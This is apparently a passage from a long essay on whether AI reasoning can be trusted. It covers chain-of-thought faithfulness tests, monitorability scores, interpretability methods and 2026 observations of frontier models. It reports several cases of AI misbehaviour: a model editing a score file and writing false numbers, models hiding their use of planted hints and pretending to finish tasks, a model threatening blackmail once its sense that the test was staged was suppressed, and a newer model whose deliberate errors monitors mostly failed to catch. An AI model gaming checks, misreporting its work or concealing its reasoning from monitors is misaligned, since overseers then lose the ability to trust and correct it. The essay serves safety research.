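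Lanham and colleagues applied several such tests to Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to find out whether the answer was already fixed. They also paraphrased the reasoning to check whether its exact wording carried a hidden code, which rewording would destroy. They found no sign that such a code contributed much to the models' accuracy. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task. Lanham and colleagues stressed that each test can rule out only one kind of unfaithfulness.

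If editing a model's reasoning leaves its answer unchanged, the result is hard to interpret because models can often reach an answer in several ways. For example, if a researcher deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12 because it has memorised the fact. This shows that the model didn't need the step, but the step could still have contributed when it was there. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and that strangeness may have caused the change. Barez and colleagues regard separating these explanations as an unsolved problem.

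An answer can also depend on written reasoning that omits another cause of the answer. A professor's opinion might lead a model to write only arguments for D, and those arguments might then lead it to answer D. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that unmentioned hints act partly through the text in this way. They also replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots in cases that had failed the hint test. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The tests disagreed because the hint test checks whether the text leaves out a cause of the answer, while replacing the text checks whether the text is itself a cause.

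### Predicting behaviour from the reasoning

Researchers can test the reasoning indirectly by giving it to an observer, usually another model, and asking it to predict, for example, the original model's answer or whether that model cheated. Good predictions show that the reasoning is informative, but not that it produced the answer.

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, described the evaluations that OpenAI later used to check for damage from accidentally graded reasoning. They are of three types:

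- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. For example, researchers add a patient's own guess at the diagnosis to a set of medical notes.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. One is to find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three valid routes, so a model that gets the right answer has almost certainly taken one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the reasoning.
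- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that researchers can establish from the result. If a programming task is impossible and the model's program passes all the tests anyway, the model must have cheated. The monitor has to detect this.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases having the property in which the monitor raises a flag. The true negative rate is the share of cases lacking the property in which it does not. Suppose a model cheats on 40 of 200 tasks, and a monitor flags 32 of the 40 cheating attempts and 16 of the 160 honest ones. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.72. Flagging at random half the time would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score 0.

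The score is more useful than accuracy when bad behaviour is rare. If the model cheated on only 4 of the 200 tasks, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but would score 0. But the score doesn't show how many flags are false alarms. In the example, which has 40 cheating attempts, a third of the flags are false. If there were only 4 attempts and the two rates stayed the same, about 20 of every 23 flags would be false, although the score would still be 0.72.

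Hint tests need a correction because nobody can tell whether the hint caused a particular answer. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model guessing among four options picks the hinted one 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of every 85 answers that match it, or 71%, so a monitor that flags at least 71% of them gets the maximum score for true positive rate. A monitor that flags half of them scores 0.5 / (60/85), or about 0.71. This standard is lenient because 71% is only a minimum. The model in the example follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint actually caused 80 of every 85 matching answers, or 94%. Even if every flag were right, a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get the maximum score.

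Small effects can also produce misleading scores. Even if a hint does nothing, it will look effective on some questions by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) now uses 60% of a model's attempts to decide which questions to include and the rest to calculate the score. The original method seemed to show monitorability falling during one training run, on a test of whether a model deliberately underperforms. Under the new method, too few questions showed a real effect for OpenAI to report a score.

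Guan and colleagues care more about monitorability than faithfulness because a monitor can still follow an incomplete account. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can fill it in. This is a good argument if the aim is to catch cheating, but it doesn't help a customer who is entitled to know why a bank actually refused them a loan.

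Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and found that most of the models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and answers, so the reasoning added information. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have favoured OpenAI's own models. A model can also have a narrow problem and still score well overall. When the team trained a model not to mention three topics, its score fell on only one of the 13 evaluations.

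Some models pretended to have finished tasks where the tools didn't work or essential information was missing, and their reasoning gave no sign of the pretense. Guan and colleagues suspect that this kind of lie is too simple to need written reasoning.

### Why hard tasks may need written reasoning

Copying a planted answer is as simple as that kind of lie, so a model that conceals it might still be unable to conceal something complicated. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring partly on this difference. People from many organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote or endorsed the paper.

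The argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, and information moves from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes text and then reads it. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the model has layers, the model therefore has to write down intermediate results, much as a person does when multiplying two long numbers. So on a hard enough task, the chain of thought must contain information that the model uses.

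Korbak and colleagues call this the *necessity* to think out loud, as distinct from the *propensity* to do so, which is a habit of writing out reasoning that the model could have done internally. The habit can help people catch misbehaviour, but it could disappear with further training or if a model learns that people are reading its reasoning. Necessity should last longer. If serious sabotage takes long planning, some of that planning has to appear in the text, even if the text omits much else.

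They also acknowledge several gaps in the argument. The text might contain the information in a form that people can't understand, although models trained on human writing tend to use words in their ordinary sense. A model might write out only the harmless-looking part of its reasoning. Some dangerous actions need little thought, particularly once people routinely trust AI with important tasks. And as models become able to do more reasoning within their layers, or developers adopt designs that reason without words, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

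Emmons and colleagues tested the argument on Google's Gemini models in 2025, and Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on their eleven models. They planted a small calculation that led to an answer, rather than the answer itself. In one such hint, letters stand for numbers (A = 0, B = 1 and so on), and the hinted option is the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hinted option is C.

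For most models, concealed use of these hints fell close to the rate at which they chose the same option by chance. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 38 percentage points above that rate to 5 points above it. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complicated hints, but almost always openly. These results support Korbak and colleagues' argument, although the experiment can't show whether a model was unable to work out the hint silently or was less inclined to use it once that required reasoning.

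Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed to write out their work to decode hints based on multiplying large numbers, but Opus 4.8 could usually decode them without writing anything. Developers would therefore have to repeat the test for each new model. The models usually wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. This habit is reassuring for now, but the task doesn't require it.

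Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They asked small models to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses from patients' records. They kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when it had to answer immediately, so it couldn't have settled on that diagnosis before reasoning. They then removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and compared many answers given with and without that fact.

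The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of an 8-billion-parameter model's correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never included either as a reason. Both percentages were calculated in the same way as the 71% in the hint example.

A model might need its reasoning for one part of a task, such as interpreting laboratory values, and take the patient's sex into account separately at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this by stopping the reasoning once the model had settled on an answer and then adding the missing fact. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps about something else.

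They suggest that an influence will become visible only when the model must spend many consecutive steps on it, as with a complicated hint. This is a hypothesis, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), Duzan and Stickland also warn about influences that a model picks up without anyone stating them. So the argument about hard tasks gives more reason to expect a monitor to notice an elaborate plan than a slight prejudice.

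### Testing each claim separately

Faithful reasoning doesn't guarantee that a monitor will succeed, and a successful monitor doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. Li and colleagues make this the basis of a proposed standard for research on written reasoning. They call their four levels of access tiers, numbered from the internal computation (Tier I) to the explanation shown to users (Tier IV). They also separate four properties that researchers might claim:

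| Property | Question | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any of the reasoning? | Access to the text |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the output? | Activations that encode the stated steps and help cause the output |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Changes to that part that alter the behaviour predictably |
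| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect a given property? | Better accuracy than a simple baseline on new cases |

Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for vulnerabilities in 200 pieces of code. They first trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect whether its analysis contained certain steps, such as tracing where data goes. These classifiers worked well, but classifiers that saw only the text worked about as well, so the activations may only have reflected what the model was reading.

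Li and colleagues then suppressed a pattern in the activations that was associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The evidence that the model used what the pattern represents is modest, especially because only 36 of the 59 pairs of answers were clear enough to compare.

Next they tested the jury of three OpenAI models that had accepted the mistaken analysis of null characters. The jurors saw the code, the model's work and a reference answer, and rated each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human reviewer's label in 25 of 59 cases (42%). Calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Of the 16 analyses the reviewer had marked incorrect, the jury rated 12 at least partially correct. A second expert, given the same material, agreed moderately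 well with the first reviewer, so the task was difficult but not impossible.

The study shows that a monitor can have all the relevant information and still judge badly, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens. With 59 cases, an accuracy of 0.42 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.30 to 0.55, and Li and colleagues chose the cases so that monitor errors would be over-represented. When they scored the jury only on telling correct analyses from all the others, its accuracy was 0.66 against a baseline of 0.53, a difference that could still be due to chance. A jury of models from three companies reached 0.71, although one of the three often failed to give a usable vote. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors.

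The hint study produced the opposite combination. Li and colleagues added a professor's endorsement of a wrong option to 398 questions, and the model chose that option in 112 cases, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the hint. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the hint had changed the model's answer in 22 cases. The hint had changed half of the answers, and GPT-5.4 got all 22 cases right. But GPT-5.4 could see the correct answers. The model had chosen the hinted option in all the changed cases and the correct option in the rest, so labeling every wrong answer as changed would also have scored 22 out of 22, without using the reasoning.

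To look for the cause inside the model, they copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer. They tried seven versions of this test. One search seemed to find places where copying helped more in the changed cases than in the unchanged ones, but follow-up tests didn't show the difference. The influence may be spread across the model, or the methods may have missed it. In either case, the monitor's success isn't evidence that anyone understood how the hint worked. The reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of a selected set of cases, but this doesn't show that it described the professor's influence accurately.

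Under the proposed standard, researchers would attach a *licensing statement* to each claim about written reasoning. The statement would name the property claimed, the tier and text examined, and every link the claim relies on. These links can run from the model to its reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from these to the monitor's verdict. Researchers would mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. A claim is licensed if evidence supports every link, conditionally licensed if some links are assumptions, and not licensed if any link was tested and found unsupported.

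Li and colleagues apply this to an imaginary university that uses the same DeepSeek model as a tutor. Their evidence justifies using the monitor to flag answers swayed by a false appeal to authority, in cases like those they tested. It only conditionally justifies treating the answers as based on the stated reasoning, because they didn't test that link. It doesn't justify showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

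Even for the use that the evidence supports, that evidence is limited to 22 cases and a monitor that had the correct answers. Students will ask the tutor questions for which the university has no answer key, and the study didn't test whether the monitor could detect a swayed answer without one.

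## Evidence from inside the model and how much would be needed

Li and colleagues had every weight and activation of their DeepSeek model but couldn't find where the professor's endorsement took effect. Anyone who has a model's weights can print all the numbers used to compute an answer. Inferring the model's reasons from those numbers is hard, and some claims about its reasons need far more evidence than others.

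### Five claims about a stated reason

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant has too much debt. The bank could make five claims about this reason, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | In the loan example | Method that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the reason internally | The activations contain the applicant's level of debt | Probes |
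| The reason caused the answer | Changing that representation changes the decision | Interventions |
| Nothing important is missing | The applicant's postcode played no part | Circuit tracing |
| The same holds on new inputs | The model treats the next applicant's debts in the same way | Proofs or estimates about the model |
| It holds even if the model would conceal its reasons | The model has no other ground that it keeps out of view | None yet; the other methods would have to withstand evasion |

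A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one concept in a model's activations. If a probe can detect the applicant's level of debt, the activations contain that information. But a model that has just read an application form probably represents most of what is on it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that a probe may recover information the model never uses. Li and colleagues' classifiers may have done this.

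In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes. If they turn the representation of high debt into one of low debt and the model then approves a loan it had refused, debt was a cause of the refusal. The postcode could still have been another cause. Ruling that out requires an account of everything that affected the answer. *Circuit tracing* attempts this by mapping the internal steps behind a single answer. Even a perfect map covers only one applicant. A claim about people who haven't applied yet has to rest on the weights, which stay the same from one applicant to the next.

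Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out an early version of such levels in 2022. He called it a "tech tree", after the diagrams in strategy games that show which inventions a player needs before others. He mainly distinguished understanding a part of the model that researchers have picked (best-case transparency) from establishing whether something exists anywhere in the model (worst-case transparency). For example, showing that no part of the model responds to ethnicity (worst-case) is harder than finding a neuron that responds to debt (best-case).

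Hubinger also asked whether a tool keeps working when developers train against it, since the model may learn to look honest to the tool without being honest. The hardest levels concern deceptive models, which behave well in training in order to pass. Hubinger thought these models could defeat inspection with simple strategies, such as rarely thinking about their deception.

He hoped to avoid that contest. If developers had tools that could check a whole non-deceptive model and keep working when models are trained against them, they might stop the precursors of deception from forming. Without such tools, they face a circular problem, because developers whose tools work only on non-deceptive models can't tell whether their model is one.

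### Reading steps that a model doesn't write down

A method developed by Anthropic's researchers supports the first two claims in the table for some kinds of reasoning. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this method, the Jacobian lens. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to write that word at some later point. The researchers call these patterns the *J-space*.

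A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. If *h* stands for the activations at one layer, the researchers compute

*J* = average of ∂(final-layer activations) / ∂*h*

over a thousand prompts and many positions in each. They then use the model's own last step to turn *J* × *h* into a score for every word. The averaging removes what is peculiar to any one prompt and leaves the words that these activations would tend to produce in general.

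Researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scored highly partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". So the pattern was a cause of the answer, which no probe could have established. Replacing the pattern for France with the one for China similarly changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

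Other swaps had less effect. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Claude therefore processes some information about language outside the J-space, which makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. With the J-space removed, Claude could hardly do any multi-step reasoning but answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A planted hint might sway a multiple-choice answer without appearing in the J-space.

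One of the team's training experiments makes it possible to estimate how much an explanation leaves out. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a principled reflection whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for one. It then behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "ethical" became more prominent in the J-space. To find out whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers removed them and repeated two tests, scoring dishonesty from 0 to 1:

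| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, patterns removed | After training, patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a software bug that the agent had invented | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Answering users under instructions to deceive them | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the invented bug, removing the patterns shrank the benefit of training from 0.18 to 0.03, so they account for most of it. On the other test, removing them shrank the benefit only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of it must have come from something else, although the patterns had looked like an equally good explanation on both tests.

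The lens also produces only single words, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns activations into passages of text, which can express such connections. But these passages are more likely to contain things that aren't in the activations, so they may be unfaithful, just as a model's explanations of its own reasoning may be.

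### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known comparison of a model's explanation with its computation involves an addition problem. It comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million *features* to reproduce much of what the model computes. A feature is a pattern that tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which active features affected which others, then grouped features and pruned the graph until a person could follow it. To test the graph, they suppressed features in the original model and checked whether the effects were as predicted.

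For 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths running side by side:

- One path was approximate. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path dealt only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together these are enough, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and from 88 to 97 that number is 95.

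When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and the model had presumably learned to explain sums from people's explanations. The explanation gives readers a sound argument that the answer is 95, but it falsely describes how the model got that answer.

The difference matters for predicting the model's next answer. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so the explanation suggests that the model could add two twenty-digit numbers just as reliably. But a rough estimate and a last digit don't determine most of the digits of such a sum. The model may have other ways to add long numbers, but its explanation of this sum is not evidence that it does.

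Circuit tracing gave researchers a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Even in these cases, the graphs it produces capture only a fraction of the model's computation. Some of the computation is left in error terms, which represent the differences between the original model and the substitute network used to trace it. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point and doesn't explain why, which is what a reader wants to know for some prompts. Interpreting the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours.

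So the addition study is strong evidence that the stated method was not the one the graph revealed, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributed. Researchers can refute a model's explanation with an incomplete circuit, because one well-tested path that contradicts it is enough. To confirm an explanation, they would also have to show that the parts they couldn't trace made no difference.

### Proofs about the model itself

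Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved theorems about neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), and used the proofs to measure how good an explanation of a network is.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Suppose each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can run the model on all of them and count the right answers. This proves exactly how accurate the model is without anyone having to understand how it works. With longer lists or a wider range of numbers, checking every list soon becomes impossible.

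An explanation of how the models work can shorten the proof. Roughly, they give the most weight to the largest number in the list and copy whatever has the most weight. If a few thousand calculations on a model's parameters confirm that larger numbers always get enough extra weight, and that the copying works for each of the 64 numbers, then the model is right on all 16.8 million lists.

In practice, the calculations won't go through for every list. Suppose they fail whenever the list contains a number exactly one below the largest, because the difference in weight is then too small to guarantee the result. That happens in

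(64⁴ − 63⁴ − 1) / 64⁴ ≈ 6.1%

of lists, so the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 93.9%. The model might be right on every list. The missing 6.1% is a measure of what the explanation doesn't cover.

An explanation can justify trust in a precise sense if it yields a short proof with a guarantee close to the model's true accuracy. A vague or mistaken explanation won't do this, even if it sounds convincing. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

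They also found the main obstacle to going further, which is that a trained network's weights contain many small irregularities that no explanation accounts for. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these accumulate from step to step until the guarantee is worthless. It is hard to see how a model with billions of weights could escape this. Even better proofs would still need an exact definition of the property being proved, which exists for "the largest number in the list" but not for "a sensible reason to refuse a loan".

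### Estimates from weights and estimates from samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, seeks estimates instead of proofs, hoping that its methods will work on larger models. It aims to estimate from a model's weights how often the model will do something, at least as accurately as one could by running the model many times and counting.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple safety scheme in which developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that set it off, and train the model to avoid such outputs. The scheme can't correct failures that the search misses. AIcrowd, which hosts a contest on this problem with ARC, points out that a capable system is unlikely to fall for staged temptations, so running the model more often may not help much.

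A single artificial neuron is enough to show the alternative. Suppose it adds three times one input to four times another, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. Someone who runs the neuron 100 times and averages the outputs will typically be off by about 0.3. Someone who looks at the weights can work out that the total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and that the average output is therefore

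5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99,

without running it at all.

The advantage is greater for rare events. Suppose the neuron triggers something dangerous when the total exceeds 25, which is five standard deviations above the mean. We can calculate from the weights that this should happen about once in 3.5 million inputs. A tester who tried 10,000 inputs would almost certainly see no failures, and could conclude from the rule of three only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is about a thousand times the true rate.

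In a network with several layers, the outputs of one layer feed the next and no longer follow a bell curve. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) method starts with a bell curve anyway and tracks the most important deviations from it. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports ARC's results for simple networks with random weights. To reach an error of about *ε* in a network with *n* neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², and the best new algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*². With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's algorithms in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although they often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. They also sometimes estimated, with an error below 30%, probabilities a hundred times smaller than a comparable amount of sampling could detect.

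Networks with random weights have learned nothing, and learning makes the problem hard. Suppose a model causes harm only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a thousand. If the conditions are unrelated, harm occurs once in a million inputs. If training has made one of them follow from the other, harm occurs once in a thousand, and an estimate that treated them as unrelated would be too low by a factor of a thousand. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes ARC's general aim as breaking a model "into pieces that can't conspire against you". ARC hopes to detect connections like this as training creates them and pass them to the estimator as advice. It hasn't yet shown how to do this for trained networks in general.

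ARC's attempts to understand small trained networks completely show how far researchers are from understanding leading language models that well, since those have many billions of parameters. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest network ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it spent serious effort has 432, and ARC failed to understand it fully.

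Theoretical work has moved faster. ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any computation that starts from a random input, some estimate based on its structure does at least as well as sampling. ARC had also conjectured that such an estimate could always do slightly better. The squared error of sampling after *n* samples is proportional to 1/*n*, so the total of these errors over *n* = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that a structural estimate could always keep the corresponding total finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports estimates that achieve this for several problems, such as finding what fraction of possible assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The matching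 sampling principle only requires an estimate to do as well as sampling, so the counterexample doesn't refute it, and it remains a conjecture.

If ARC succeeds, people will have grounds for trusting a model based on how it works rather than on its track record. Like a track record, this evidence would concern how often the model fails and wouldn't explain any particular answer. Winer lists an optional ingredient that would come closer to explaining one, a tool to determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

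### Whether networks are already legible

Most researchers had concluded that the parts of a network are hard to understand one at a time, which would make all these methods harder to use. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, the same neuron responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, wherever they don't interfere. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

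These substitutes lose information the model needs to perform well. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire started a wide dispute with his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the neurons were legible all along and that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence. He blames InceptionV1's confusing final layer on faults in its design. With ordinary improvements to the design and the same training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

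Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to do several unrelated things began with one and extended to others connected to it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimated that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how much weight weak activations are given and on what counts as one thing.

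*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several early objections collected by *MIT Technology Review*. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall position much.

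Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% probably differ so widely because they measure different things. A neuron's label describes what the neuron responds to but not what the rest of the network does with its output, and Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. In the addition study, someone could have correctly labelled the features for "ends in 6" and "near 60" without knowing that the model combines a rough estimate with an exact digit. ARC's network with 432 parameters is a clearer example, since it has hardly any parts to label and attempts to explain it fully still fell short.

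Even on Cammarata's figures, 3% of neurons would remain unexplained. In a network with a million neurons, that is 30,000, which leaves ample room for a mechanism that nobody has noticed. If he is right, though, researchers could study the network directly instead of using substitutes that lose information. That would help most with the claim that nothing important is missing, where current methods are weakest. His essay is a working hypothesis, and the paper on modern language models meant to support it has not yet appeared.

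### Finding problems and ruling them out

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of this understanding people need. Some think partial transparency is enough to be useful. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports an early version of this view from Olah, one of the founders of the field. Developers would inspect a model before releasing it, and if they found that it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and try again. They would only need to understand enough of the model to recognise the fault. Olah attached the condition that the model isn't trying to deceive the tools used to inspect it.

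Large laboratories have moved towards this view. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described a study of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He reported that attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless, but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another had worked.

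Anthropic's team explained a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models are doing. Another is the need to investigate past misbehaviour, which often means working out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

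Partial methods have produced real findings. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file of scores. The word "manipulation" was prominent in its J-space as it wrote the false numbers. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came across material it could have used to blackmail an executive, but it never did. Its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional", and when Anthropic suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising that the situation was staged, and no one could have learned this by reading its answers.

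A finding like this requires understanding only one part of the model well, but how much trust a clean result justifies depends on the audit's detection rate, which has to be measured. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and an audit detects 60% of those models and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has about a 4% chance of having a hidden aim. If the audit detected 95% of them, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Partial transparency therefore does give some reason for trust.

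That rate is hard to establish for the models that matter most. Researchers usually measure it on models they have trained to misbehave. One such model, which writes sabotaged code, had "secretly" and "fraud" in its J-space even on ordinary requests. A model that had learned to hide an aim might not leave such obvious traces. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, partly because behaviour that training has made automatic could bypass it, as producing fluent Spanish does. A plan whose main idea has no one-word name could also be hard to see.

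This is the best argument for the opposing view, that trust requires nearly complete understanding. If a model might be evading inspection, the evasion could happen in any unexplained part, and nobody can rely on the 60% in the example any more. This worry motivates both Hubinger's levels and ARC's programme. But nobody can fully explain even a 432-parameter network, so requiring complete understanding would rule out relying on any current model for anything.

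But not every use requires it. A doctor who needs only a sound argument for a diagnosis may not need any of the five claims. A customer who wants to know why a bank refused a loan needs evidence that the stated reason caused the refusal and that no other reason did. Current methods can sometimes provide the first but rarely the second. A company that wants to leave an AI agent running its computer systems for months needs all five claims in the table. For the claim about concealment, it would have to rely on restricting what the agent can do.

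## Observations of frontier models in 2026

Companies that leave AI agents running on their computer systems often have a second model monitor each agent's actions and written reasoning. This works best if the agent keeps writing down its reasoning and doesn't tailor the text to its reader. Developers and outside testers measured both conditions in 2026, and the results got much worse between March and September.

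### Little control in March

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of more than 13,000 problems, each with an added instruction about how the model should reason. A model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words, or add a given word to every sentence. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either. The 13 models OpenAI tested had compliance rates ranging from 0.1% to 15.4% of attempts. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

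Larger models had somewhat more control, but thinking for longer reduced it. In one small open model, reinforcement learning cut the score by a factor of more than ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

OpenAI said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It described the test as an early warning and began publishing the results for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test measures whether a model can follow a user's instruction about its reasoning, which is only indirect evidence of whether a model with bad aims would hide them. The results from the 13 models may also have been too reassuring. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports the previously unknown result that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, has more control than any later model.

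### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's chain of thought. The card also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The first and last rows below are OpenAI's results, and the middle two are AISI's.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
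|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning, at 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such instructions in AISI's version | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem it can solve without writing | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate errors caught from the reasoning, when told to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

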